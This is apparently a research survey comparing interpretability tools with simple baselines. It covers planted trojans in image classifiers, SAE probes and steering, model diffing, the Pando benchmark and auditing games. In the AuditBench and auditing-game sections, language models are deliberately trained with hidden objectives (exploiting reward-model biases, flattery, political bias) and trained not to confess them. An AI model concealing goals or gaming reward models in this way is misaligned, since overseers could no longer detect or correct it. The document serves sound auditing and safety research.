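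An explanation method that helps people more than no explanation may still be no better than something simpler. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared saliency maps with three training images, the ones from the predicted class whose activations were closest to those of the test image. The 320 participants saw a test image, the classifier's label and its confidence, and decided whether the label was right. Some of the test images were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them slightly to make the classifier fail.

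| Extra information | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal Perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the classifier's confidence high. On ImageNet, neither it nor GradCAM did significantly better than the heatmap that ignored the classifier. The similar images did best, because they often looked obviously different from the photograph when the classifier was wrong.

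For dog breeds, both the similar images and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly less accurate, mainly because either kind of explanation tended to lead them to accept wrong labels on adversarial images. On ordinary dog photographs, weighted to match how often easy and hard cases occur, the similar images gave the highest accuracy, 82.9%. The classifier alone, with a simple confidence cut-off, reached 81.1%.

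Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who used similar images averaged 77% and the five who used GradCAM averaged 68%, but the groups were too small to prove much. The whole study tested how well people judge single predictions, which is easier to arrange than a search for a systematic fault. Similar images are still a good baseline for auditors, because they take little effort to look up and a saliency map that can't beat them adds nothing for that purpose.

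### Finding planted trojans

A trojan is a planted fault in which a specific trigger makes a model give an unrelated answer. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier, altering at most about one in 1,500 training images for each. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the model answer "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as jaguar print, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork in a photograph, which could make the model answer "cicada". The patches worked at least 92% of the time, but the objects worked only 31% to 43% of the time.

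The team first gave 16 attribution methods an easy test, using images that already contained a patch and measuring how well each method's map matched the patch's position. They ran the same test on an edge detector as a baseline. Only occlusion, which covers one area of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including the plain gradient and LIME, were modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten were not.

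Even a perfect saliency map can reveal a trigger only if the image contains it. An auditor who doesn't suspect forks may have no photographs of forks, or may not think to check the ones they have. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine feature synthesis methods, which don't need an image containing the trigger. These methods generate or search for images that push the model towards a chosen answer. The auditor hopes these images will resemble the trigger.

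They showed the pictures to 1,000 people, who had to choose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The best methods did much better than guessing, but none reached 50% on average, and none worked for the visual styles. Showing people the output of all nine methods together gave the highest score, though not by a significant margin.

These numbers probably overstate how well the methods would do in a real search. The correct answer was on a list of eight options, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Trojans also tend to create unusually strong links between the trigger and the model's output, so Casper and colleagues expect them to be easier to find than natural faults. They add that failing on 12 trojans in one survey design isn't enough evidence to dismiss a tool.

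One of their new methods also found faults that nobody had planted. It searches a large collection of ordinary photographs for ones that mislead the classifier when pasted into another image. For instance, it found that adding a cat to a picture of an envelope could make a classifier label the picture "carton". Finding such faults is closer to an auditor's task than picking out a planted trigger from a list.

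### Confirming a fault and discovering one

To confirm that a model relies on a hospital tag, an auditor chooses images with the tag, requests an explanation for the associated class, and checks whether the tag is highlighted. Each step depends on already suspecting the tag. To discover the same fault, the auditor has to come across tagged images, examine the right class and realise that the highlighted area is irrelevant. A method can therefore be good at confirming a suspected fault and nearly useless for discovering an unknown one. Given the false alarms, a highlighted tag isn't enough even for confirmation. Adding and removing the tag, as in the spurious score, is a better test.

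Many recent tests use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Several of these tests are about confirmation:

- *Learn to Rank* (2026) planted a white circle in every training image of sunglasses. Its explanation tool, trained on the original model, at first highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses. The map moved to the circle after a few rounds of adjustment to the altered model, on images that contained the circle.
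- *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a patch in some of the training images and tested on pictures of ships with the same patch added. The more common the patch was in training, the more of the map fell on it.
- *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found false cues in seven ImageNet classes where earlier work had already reported them, using an image that contained the cue for each class.

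Looking at more saliency maps may not be enough to discover a fault that no one already suspects. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that a map may fail to show a cue in some images even when the model always uses it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that most such analyses examine images one at a time, with no statistical test across the dataset.

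Other recent work tries to find false cues without a person having to suspect them first. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) maps the links between concepts inside a vision transformer and automatically flags those that look spurious. Its examples include freight cars, a class the residual replacement study had also examined for a false cue. *From What to How* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and flags features that affect an answer but don't fit its expected meaning. In a medical test, it found that the model relied on red backgrounds to detect melanoma. The method uses a second CLIP model to judge what fits, so a false association in that model could hide the same one in the model under study.

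The closest recent counterpart to the early planted-fault studies is *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025), which uses a black-box method instead of saliency maps. The paper tests the method on 130 object detectors built with known dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach. An AI agent guesses what each detector relies on, generates or edits images to test the guess, and starts again if the scores don't match its prediction.

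The new agent's descriptions predicted the detectors' behaviour better than those of earlier agents that didn't recheck their conclusions. But for strong dependencies, a language model used as a judge picked the new agent's description as closer to the truth only about 60% of the time. The agent also did worse on dependencies that go against stereotypes, such as an apron detector that responds more to men. Li and colleagues suspect that biases in the agent's underlying language model limit its guesses, which would be a serious weakness when looking for unexpected problems.

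On models with no planted fault, it found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. It did worse on five detectors that each responded to either of two cues, such as a wooden bench or a bench on a beach. It found both cues only once, probably because it stopped searching after finding the first.

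## Comparing interpretability tools with simple baselines

On image classifiers, an edge detector or three similar photographs often did as well as a saliency map. Interpretability tools for language models must beat stronger baselines, because an auditor can also question the model, ask a second language model to study its answers, or train a small probe on its activations. A tool is worth including in an audit only if it adds something to these methods.

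### What makes a baseline fair

The tool and the baseline should get the same labelled data, the same number of queries to the model and the same tuning effort. If only the tool gets 1,000 labelled examples, the experiment mostly measures how much the labels help. Extra queries have a similar effect, since an auditor who can ask a model 200 questions may find its hidden behaviour without any tool. A researcher who tries 20 versions of a tool, reports the best test score and runs the baseline once can make a useless tool look good by luck.

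Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, guard against that kind of luck with a procedure called the "quiver of arrows". They take all the methods a practitioner already has, pick the one that does best on validation data, and record its score on separate test data. Then they add the new tool to the collection and repeat the process. The tool's value is the change in the test score. This can be negative, because the new tool may score best on the validation data but do worse on the test data than the method it replaced.

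### Detecting known concepts

Kantamneni and colleagues used this procedure to test SAEs as a basis for linear probes. They hoped that a probe built from a few SAE features would pick up less noise than one trained on raw activations, especially when data was scarce or messy.

They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page, and recorded the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, with ten settings each. The score was AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

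With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The team then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, or flipping up to half of the labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement on average in any of these conditions. They also tended to perform worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. For example, one feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences. When the team translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

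Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why their own results differed and found that the comparison depended heavily on the baseline. Their SAE probes, which used only the last token, beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. When they instead used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, as Anthropic had, the SAE probes won 19.6% of the time on 60 of their datasets, but the baseline still used only the last token. Against a baseline that learns which tokens to focus on, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the project, the team reports that promising early results for SAEs disappeared whenever they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

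Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a similar result on a task closer to an auditor's work. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect whether a user intends harm. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. To test generalisation, they used other datasets, unseen jailbreaks, and harmless requests that quoted harmful text, such as asking the model to list synonyms for the text's key words.

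A linear probe on the raw activations reached an AUC of 0.999 on this new data. Probes using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new data. The team had expected sparse probes to generalise better. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

This is partly because an SAE loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, its AUC was 0.001 lower than the ordinary probe's on the training data, but 0.048 lower on the new data. They couldn't tell how much of the remaining gap came from the SAE and how much from the task. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of features for it.

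The team lowered the priority of SAE research, citing this result and several other negative ones. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), it then chose measurable tasks connected to safety goals and preferred simple methods where they work.

An auditor may still accept a less accurate probe if its parts are easier to inspect. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a model's activations to predict whether an AI agent should call an external tool next. A probe on the raw activations predicts better, but the paper also keeps an SAE version because people can examine its features. This is reasonable if the features are labeled correctly.

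### Steering a model with a feature

Steering tests whether a feature has the effect its label suggests. A researcher increases the feature's activity while the model writes, then checks whether the labeled concept appears in the text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with simpler ways to get a concept into a model's output, using two sizes of Gemma 2. Each test used 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, half of them containing the concept.

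Another language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives a score of zero. Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect the concept in a passage. These are the averages for some of the methods:

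| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

LoRA retrains the model by adjusting a small number of added weights. Difference in means takes the average activation on examples with a concept, subtracts the average on examples without it, and uses the result as a direction for detecting the concept and steering the model.

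The two SAE rows show why interpretability tools and baselines need the same data. An SAE feature chosen by its label did badly at detection, but most of the gap closed when Wu and colleagues chose the feature using the same training examples as the other methods. The detection test also seems fairly easy, since a classifier that only counts words, without using Gemma, scored 0.914. Language models tend to leave obvious verbal clues when they write examples on request.

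The training examples didn't help with steering, where prompting was far ahead. Prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train models to follow instructions. Auditors rarely need to make a model mention a given topic, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, so the low SAE scores are more worrying as evidence about the labels. If increasing a feature doesn't produce the concept its label describes, the label an auditor reads may be wrong or too narrow. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the result.

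Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried better labels for SAE features. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users tag posts by topic, and looked for features active on posts with a given tag. After filtering, they kept the 50 best matches. On several of the site's forums, steering with these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline but below prompting.

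This supports the view that bad labels had made the features perform worse, but it is weaker evidence that SAEs match LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench, which used different concepts, and did not run LoRA on their own. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, possibly because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the concepts that matched an SAE feature well, which favours the SAE.

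### Looking for unknown concepts

In all of these experiments, somebody chose the concept in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are the wrong tool when the concept is already known. A probe needs labelled examples of a concept, and a prompt has to name it. An SAE produces a long list of candidate concepts without labels or a named concept, so it can help auditors, most of whom don't know what to look for.

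Peng and colleagues point to two lines of work with positive results, both of which looked for concepts that researchers had not specified in advance. In one, researchers used SAEs to find concepts that predict an outcome, such as which news headlines get the most engagement or which party a speaker in Congress belongs to. In the other, researchers examined which concepts a language model represents while it adds numbers or completes a poem.

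The DeepMind project also had a success of this kind. Before the main experiment, Smith and colleagues looked for the SAE features that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks, and they then saw that only the harmless set contained questions. A probe could have scored well by detecting questions instead of harmful intent. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the probes, which probably helped the linear probe they were comparing with the SAE.

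Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in two public datasets. In a well-known grammar dataset, an SAE feature that responded to ungrammatical text did not match many of the labels. When they had three language models vote on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, the majority vote differed from the official label for 25% of them. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a feature that mostly responded to punctuation separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop.

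In both cases, the team later found that ordinary logistic regression could reveal the same fault. They count this against SAEs, but the comparison is weakened because they had already found both faults with the SAE and knew what to look for. A fairer test would give one group the SAE and another group logistic regression, tell neither what is wrong with the data, and count how many people in each group find the fault.

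### Finding the differences between two models

In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) ran a discovery task with a proper baseline. Model diffing looks for systematic differences in behaviour between two models, such as a model before and after retraining, and produces a list of hypotheses of the form "model A does this more than model B".

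Both methods compared the two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots. In the baseline, a language model described the differences between each pair of answers, and the software grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group. The other method, adapted from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), ran the answers through a separate "reader" model with an SAE. This method looked for features that were active more often on one model's answers than on the other's, then turned them into hypotheses.

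Kempf and colleagues scored the hypotheses on 500 new prompts for frequency and accuracy. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the described behaviour appears, and accuracy is how often the hypothesis points to the right model on those prompts. Earlier work had combined these in a single number, the difference in how often the two models show the behaviour, which can give very different hypotheses the same score. A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right gives a difference of 10 percentage points, and so does one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time (55 − 45 = 10).

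The two methods' hypotheses had similar accuracy and frequency in all three experiments, but the baseline's were consistently less tied to details of wording or formatting. In the first experiment, one of the models was a version of Qwen retrained on risky financial advice. Both methods detected that it gave harmful advice, but only the baseline detected that its answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens against 496. The baseline's hypothesis about harmful advice was always right when it applied, but it applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts (about 17 of 500), so someone reading a handful of answers could easily have missed the harmful advice.

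The second experiment compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found that the newer version used more tables, and the team confirmed this by counting them in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%. The baseline described the change as using tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that draw the tables.

In the third experiment, a version of Gemma had learned to assume that the user was female, and neither method found this. Kempf and colleagues later found that the assumption had never appeared in the answers to their prompts, so comparing those answers could not have revealed it.

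On this discovery task, the SAE did about as well as a language model reading the same text. This is some evidence against the reply by Peng and colleagues, but the scores cover only the hypotheses each method produced, so they can't show how many real differences both methods missed. The experiments also provide little evidence about white-box tools, because the SAE read the models' answers and had no access to their activations.

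### The elicitation confounder

A white-box tool can seem to reveal a hidden behaviour that plain questioning would also have found. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. A test that doesn't limit questioning, such as AuditBench, can't easily separate what the tool revealed from what questioning alone would have found.

Pando is a benchmark designed to separate them. Its 720 models each make yes-or-no decisions from ten named pieces of information, called fields. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car, given fields such as its brand, price and condition. In the others, it recommends films or judges whether a request violates a policy. Each model follows a hidden rule that uses one to four of the fields. A simple rule might be to buy any used car. A more complicated one might depend on the brand for cheap cars and the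 fuel economy for expensive ones.

The rules are decision trees generated at random. Zhong and colleagues trained a separate copy of Gemma-2-2B on 100,000 examples of each rule and kept only the copies that followed it more than 95% of the time. They also varied what the models had learned to say about their decisions:

- With no explanation, the training examples contained only the decision.
- With faithful explanations, each decision came with a reason that named the right fields, such as "yes, because the car is used".
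- With unfaithful explanations, the reason came from a different rule that used none of the right fields.

There were 20 models for each combination of scenario, rule size and type of explanation (20 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 720).

For every method, GPT-5.1 saw the same ten random inputs with the model's decisions. For the white-box methods, it also saw one tool's output for those inputs. For the prompting baseline, it saw the model's own explanations in place of a tool's output. The researchers got these explanations by starting the model's reply with its decision and the word "because", then letting the model continue. GPT-5.1 then wrote down its guess at the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the written rule to 90 other inputs. The score was how often GPT-4.1's predictions matched the model's decisions.

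### Results with and without explanations

| Information given with the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
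| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching (RelP) is a modified gradient calculation that uses rules from layer-wise relevance propagation. Circuit tracing maps how features influence one another between the input and the answer.

Reading the models' explanations worked best when those explanations were faithful. RelP did best when the models gave no explanation or a false one, with a gain of about four to five points over the examples alone. SAE features, the logit lens and circuit tracing never gained more than half a point, and circuit tracing lost 2.3 points in the faithful condition. The 90% confidence intervals are about two points either way, so these small differences may be noise. The plain gradient's gain of just under three points may also be noise, although it appeared in all three conditions.

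The researchers never provided a tool's output and the model's explanations together in this comparison, so it shows which is more useful alone but not what a tool adds for an auditor who has already questioned the model.

The gains also depend on the query budget. With three examples, RelP was about ten points ahead of the examples alone in the conditions without a faithful explanation. The lead shrank with more examples, because they revealed more of the rule.

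Another Pando baseline makes the plain gradient look less useful. A simple program, given the same ten examples and no access to the model's internals, generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that didn't fit the examples and had the rest vote on each new input. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, about the same as the plain gradient, and was only 0.2 points behind RelP in the unfaithful condition. The program had an unfair advantage because it was built to assume that the rule was a small decision tree, which a real auditor wouldn't know. But its score also shows that GPT-5.1 could have learned more from the ten examples, so some of a tool's gain could come from helping GPT-5.1 use them better.

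RelP looks more useful when the question is which fields matter. Zhong and colleagues compared the fields in GPT-5.1's written rule with those the model used, on a score called F1 that penalises both missing and wrong fields. The score was 61.6% with examples alone and 78.4% with RelP. This 16.8-point gain is much larger than the 4.7-point gain in accuracy, because predicting a decision also requires the exact cut-offs, such as the price above which the model says no. An auditor who wants to know whether a model considers how closely it is being watched may not need the cut-off.

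### Why most of the tools didn't help

A tool can respond to a field because the field is in the input or because the model's decision depends on it. To separate the two, Zhong and colleagues scored how strongly each tool's output pointed to each of five fields in the 80 car-buying models with no explanation training. They then measured how much of the variation in these scores they could explain by knowing which field was scored, how much more by adding the field's value (such as "BMW"), and how much more again by adding whether the model's rule used the field.

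| Method | Which field it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, most distinctive features | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE, features with the largest gradients | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Whether the rule uses a field explains more than half of the variation in RelP's scores. Scores from the logit lens and from the SAE version that favours distinctive features depend mostly on which field is being scored, whatever rule the model has learned. On average, this SAE version listed 123 features whose descriptions mentioned the car's condition when the rule used condition, and 110 when the rule ignored it. It listed none that mentioned colour in either case. Anyone reading these lists would conclude that condition matters and colour doesn't, for almost any model.

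The last SAE version ranks features by their gradients, but its scores were almost unrelated to the fields, even though the gradient method itself succeeded. This was partly because the descriptions of its top features rarely mentioned cars. The researchers score SAEs by searching those descriptions for field names, so the test can't distinguish bad features from bad descriptions. However, an auditor reads the same descriptions and would face the same problem.

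This distinction also explains why gradients did well in Pando and very badly in AxBench. AxBench tests whether a passage contains a concept. On that task, Integrated Gradients had an AUC of 0.426 and gradient times input had 0.246, both worse than guessing. Pando tests what a decision depends on, which is much closer to what a gradient measures. Either benchmark could mislead an auditor who needs to answer the other kind of question.

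### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain from a tool. Let *Y* be the model's decision on a new input *X*, *D* the examples the auditor already has, *V* the model's explanation and *W* the tool's output. For the best possible predictor,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

*I* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has everything else. It is measured here in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. A yes-or-no decision with even odds has about 0.693 nats of uncertainty.

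For a gain of 5 percentage points, the limit requires

0.05 ≤ √(*I* / 2), so *I* ≥ 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats

An amount of 0.005 nats is less than 1% of the uncertainty in a yes-or-no decision with even odds. It is the minimum needed for a 5-point gain, and a tool that provides it may still gain much less than 5 points.

The best predictor always picks the likelier answer, so its accuracy depends on how far its estimated probability is from one half. The tool's output can't raise accuracy by more than it changes that probability on average. Pinsker's inequality completes the proof by limiting this average change in terms of the information the tool provides.

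If a model faithfully explains its whole decision rule, the explanation and the new input already determine the decision, so a white-box tool has no information to add. Such a tool can therefore help predict decisions only when questioning the model leaves something out, and a benchmark in which questioning reveals everything can't measure the tool's value.

In practice GPT-5.1 isn't the best possible predictor, so a tool may help it by more than the limit, for instance by pointing out a pattern already visible in the examples. A tool may also distract it, which could be why the model did worse with circuit tracing than with no tool in two of the three conditions. The circuit-tracing output was so long that the researchers had to cut it to about 200,000 tokens.

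### How far Pando's results go

Zhong and colleagues tested one small model with 2 billion parameters. The rules were artificial, and every field that could matter was named and appeared in the input, whereas a real hidden aim may involve something nobody has named. They argue that tools which fail under these favourable conditions are unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

That is plausible for tools that read the model's computation directly, but less certain for SAEs. The SAEs in Pando were trained on Gemma before it had learned any of the rules, and a small amount of retraining may change how the model uses a feature without changing when the feature is active. An SAE might more easily represent a behaviour that developed over a model's original training. In Pando, mixing general text into the retraining made no clear difference to how well the SAEs worked.

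Zhong and colleagues also had an AI coding agent search for better tools. Over about 25 hours, it wrote 78 versions of a method that started from gradients and the model's explanations. The final version was only one or two points more accurate than RelP, and the agent never found a useful new source of information inside the models. They have published the models and code, so anyone with a new tool can run the same comparison.

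The ten examples were selected at random, which is probably the least realistic part of the test. An auditor would choose each question after seeing the previous answer. If a model had just refused to buy a used BMW, the auditor would naturally offer it a new BMW at the same price. Choosing questions this way could make the baseline much stronger, or it could make a tool more valuable if the tool suggested which field to change first.

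## Measuring whether a tool helps an auditor find hidden behaviour

An auditing game tests a tool in a full investigation. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour. Investigators who don't know what the behaviour is then question the model, use whatever tools the rules allow, and report what they think is wrong with the model. The organisers know what the hidden behaviour is, so they can grade the reports. To measure how much a tool helps, they give it to some investigators and not to others. Investigators choose their own questions, which wasn't possible in Pando.

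### A game for human teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues proposed auditing games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). The model to be audited was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models. Developers use reward models, which are networks that predict human ratings, to grade a language model's answers during training. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the language model can learn to exploit them.

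*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the target's two stages of training. In the first, the target was trained on documents about a fictional University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, including a preference for recipes that include chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. In the second, it learned to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal the reason. An investigator could easily notice chocolate in an odd recipe, but to win, they had to discover that this and dozens of other oddities had a single cause.

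Sheshadri and colleagues report that four teams played the game without knowing the hidden objective, and three found it. SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) says that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features. But four teams are far too few to measure what SAEs added, since three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%.

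Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes at this task also relied crucially on access to the training data. The data contained the fictional study, so searching it for "reward model" leads almost straight to the answer.

SAEs may have been another way to find the same documents. In later experiments, AI agents could win with an SAE trained on the target's own data but failed with one trained on data without the fictional documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that SAEs that succeed this way may just be a complicated tool for searching for incriminating text. An auditor would need the training data to train such an SAE, and could search that data directly instead.

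### Replacing the teams with AI agents

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. They also differ in skill, and there aren't enough expert auditors for a large experiment. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore gave the same game to AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025). An agent can start from the same state any number of times, so researchers can run it with and without a tool and compare the average results.

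A single agent succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Much of a gain like this could come from more attempts, since four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would produce at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). A comparison between tools is therefore fair only if each tool gets the same number of attempts.

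The scores may also be too high, because the team developed its agents on the same game it used to test them. Agents also fail in ways that people usually don't, for instance by losing track of a long investigation. A tool that helps an agent may therefore be less useful to a person, and vice versa.

### How AuditBench trained its target models

Testing a tool on one model isn't enough, because the tool may happen to suit that model. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in particular situations, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

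The team planted each behaviour in two ways. It trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. It trained others on 40,000 documents about made-up evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. At this stage the second group's training included no example conversations, but the models still showed the behaviour.

Many of the models confessed when someone asked. In the March 2026 version of the benchmark, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. A model that admits its hidden behaviour is too easy a target, so the team trained the models not to confess. They used automated attacks to extract confessions and had a language model rewrite the answers without them. They then used one of two training methods:

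- Supervised training showed the model only the rewritten answers, along with examples of the hidden behaviour.
- Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions, as examples of what not to say. This suppressed confessions more effectively.

Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions make 56 models.

About 11% of the training pairs for the first set of KTO models mistakenly rewarded the model for writing a user's message instead of an assistant's. As a result, some models finished an answer and then made up the user's reply. The team found this in about 20% of the transcripts it sampled, almost all of them from KTO models. It corrected the data, retrained the models and reran every experiment in the paper, so the March figures, which put chat alone at about 37%, are out of date. The fault could have distorted some comparisons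 between tools, because one tool works by making the target write user messages.

### What helped the AuditBench agent

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if a language model judged any of the ten correct. The team tested 13 tool configurations with 896 runs each, 16 on each of the 56 models.

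One configuration allowed only ordinary chat. Each of the others added one tool:

- Prefilling lets the agent write the beginning of the target's answer.
- User sampling makes the target write the user's next message.
- Text completion makes the target continue a piece of text with no chat format.
- Petri, an automated auditing program, holds many conversations with the target and provides summaries of the most suspicious 50.
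- The scaffolded versions of prefilling, user sampling and text completion use a second language model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, and return all the results.
- The five white-box tools are SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. One kind steers the target towards honesty, and the other towards the answers it gives when a prefill invites a confession.

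| Configuration | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Without scaffolding, none of the three sampling tools did better than chat. The scaffolded versions also sent the target many more prompts, and their output didn't count towards the 25,000 tokens. AuditBench has no scaffolded version of ordinary chat, so some of the scaffolded tools' gain may come from the number of prompts rather than the unusual formats. More conversations aren't enough on their own, though. Petri held about 318 with each target and still did worse than chat alone, partly because most of its standard scenarios are about sabotage.

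Scaffolded text completion leads almost entirely because of its results on the models trained on documents. It found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on those given supervised training against confession and 82.6% on those given KTO. Its overall average was 58.0%, so its average on the models trained on conversations must have been only about 31%. Asking a model to continue raw text works well when the model learned its behaviour from raw text, but there's no reason to expect a real hidden aim to arise that way.

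The white-box tools depended on the training method too. This is how their average compared with chat alone:

| Planted with | Trained not to confess with | Difference from chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised training | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Supervised training | Less than 1 point (both about 34%) |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

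These averages include honesty steering, which did badly throughout. The published figures imply that the other four white-box tools averaged about 11 points above chat on the easiest models (documents and supervised training), and about 3 points above it across all 56 models. Most of this advantage came from activation oracles and the confession-based steering, since SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model. On the hardest models (conversations and KTO), nine of the 12 tools scored below chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

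*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports a similar pattern for a new white-box tool that isolates the main change retraining made to a model's weights. The tool did much better than earlier methods on models trained on documents but stayed near the baseline on models trained on conversations. A black-box method that exaggerates the differences between two models' next-word scores performed as well as the white-box tool.

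### A success for sparse autoencoders

SAEs did help with one behaviour in AuditBench, an opposition to AI regulation that appears when users discuss specific laws. On the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with SAEs. The SAE output included features related to AI governance and to criticism of government. The agent then asked the model about AI policy until its answers showed a bias against regulating AI in particular.

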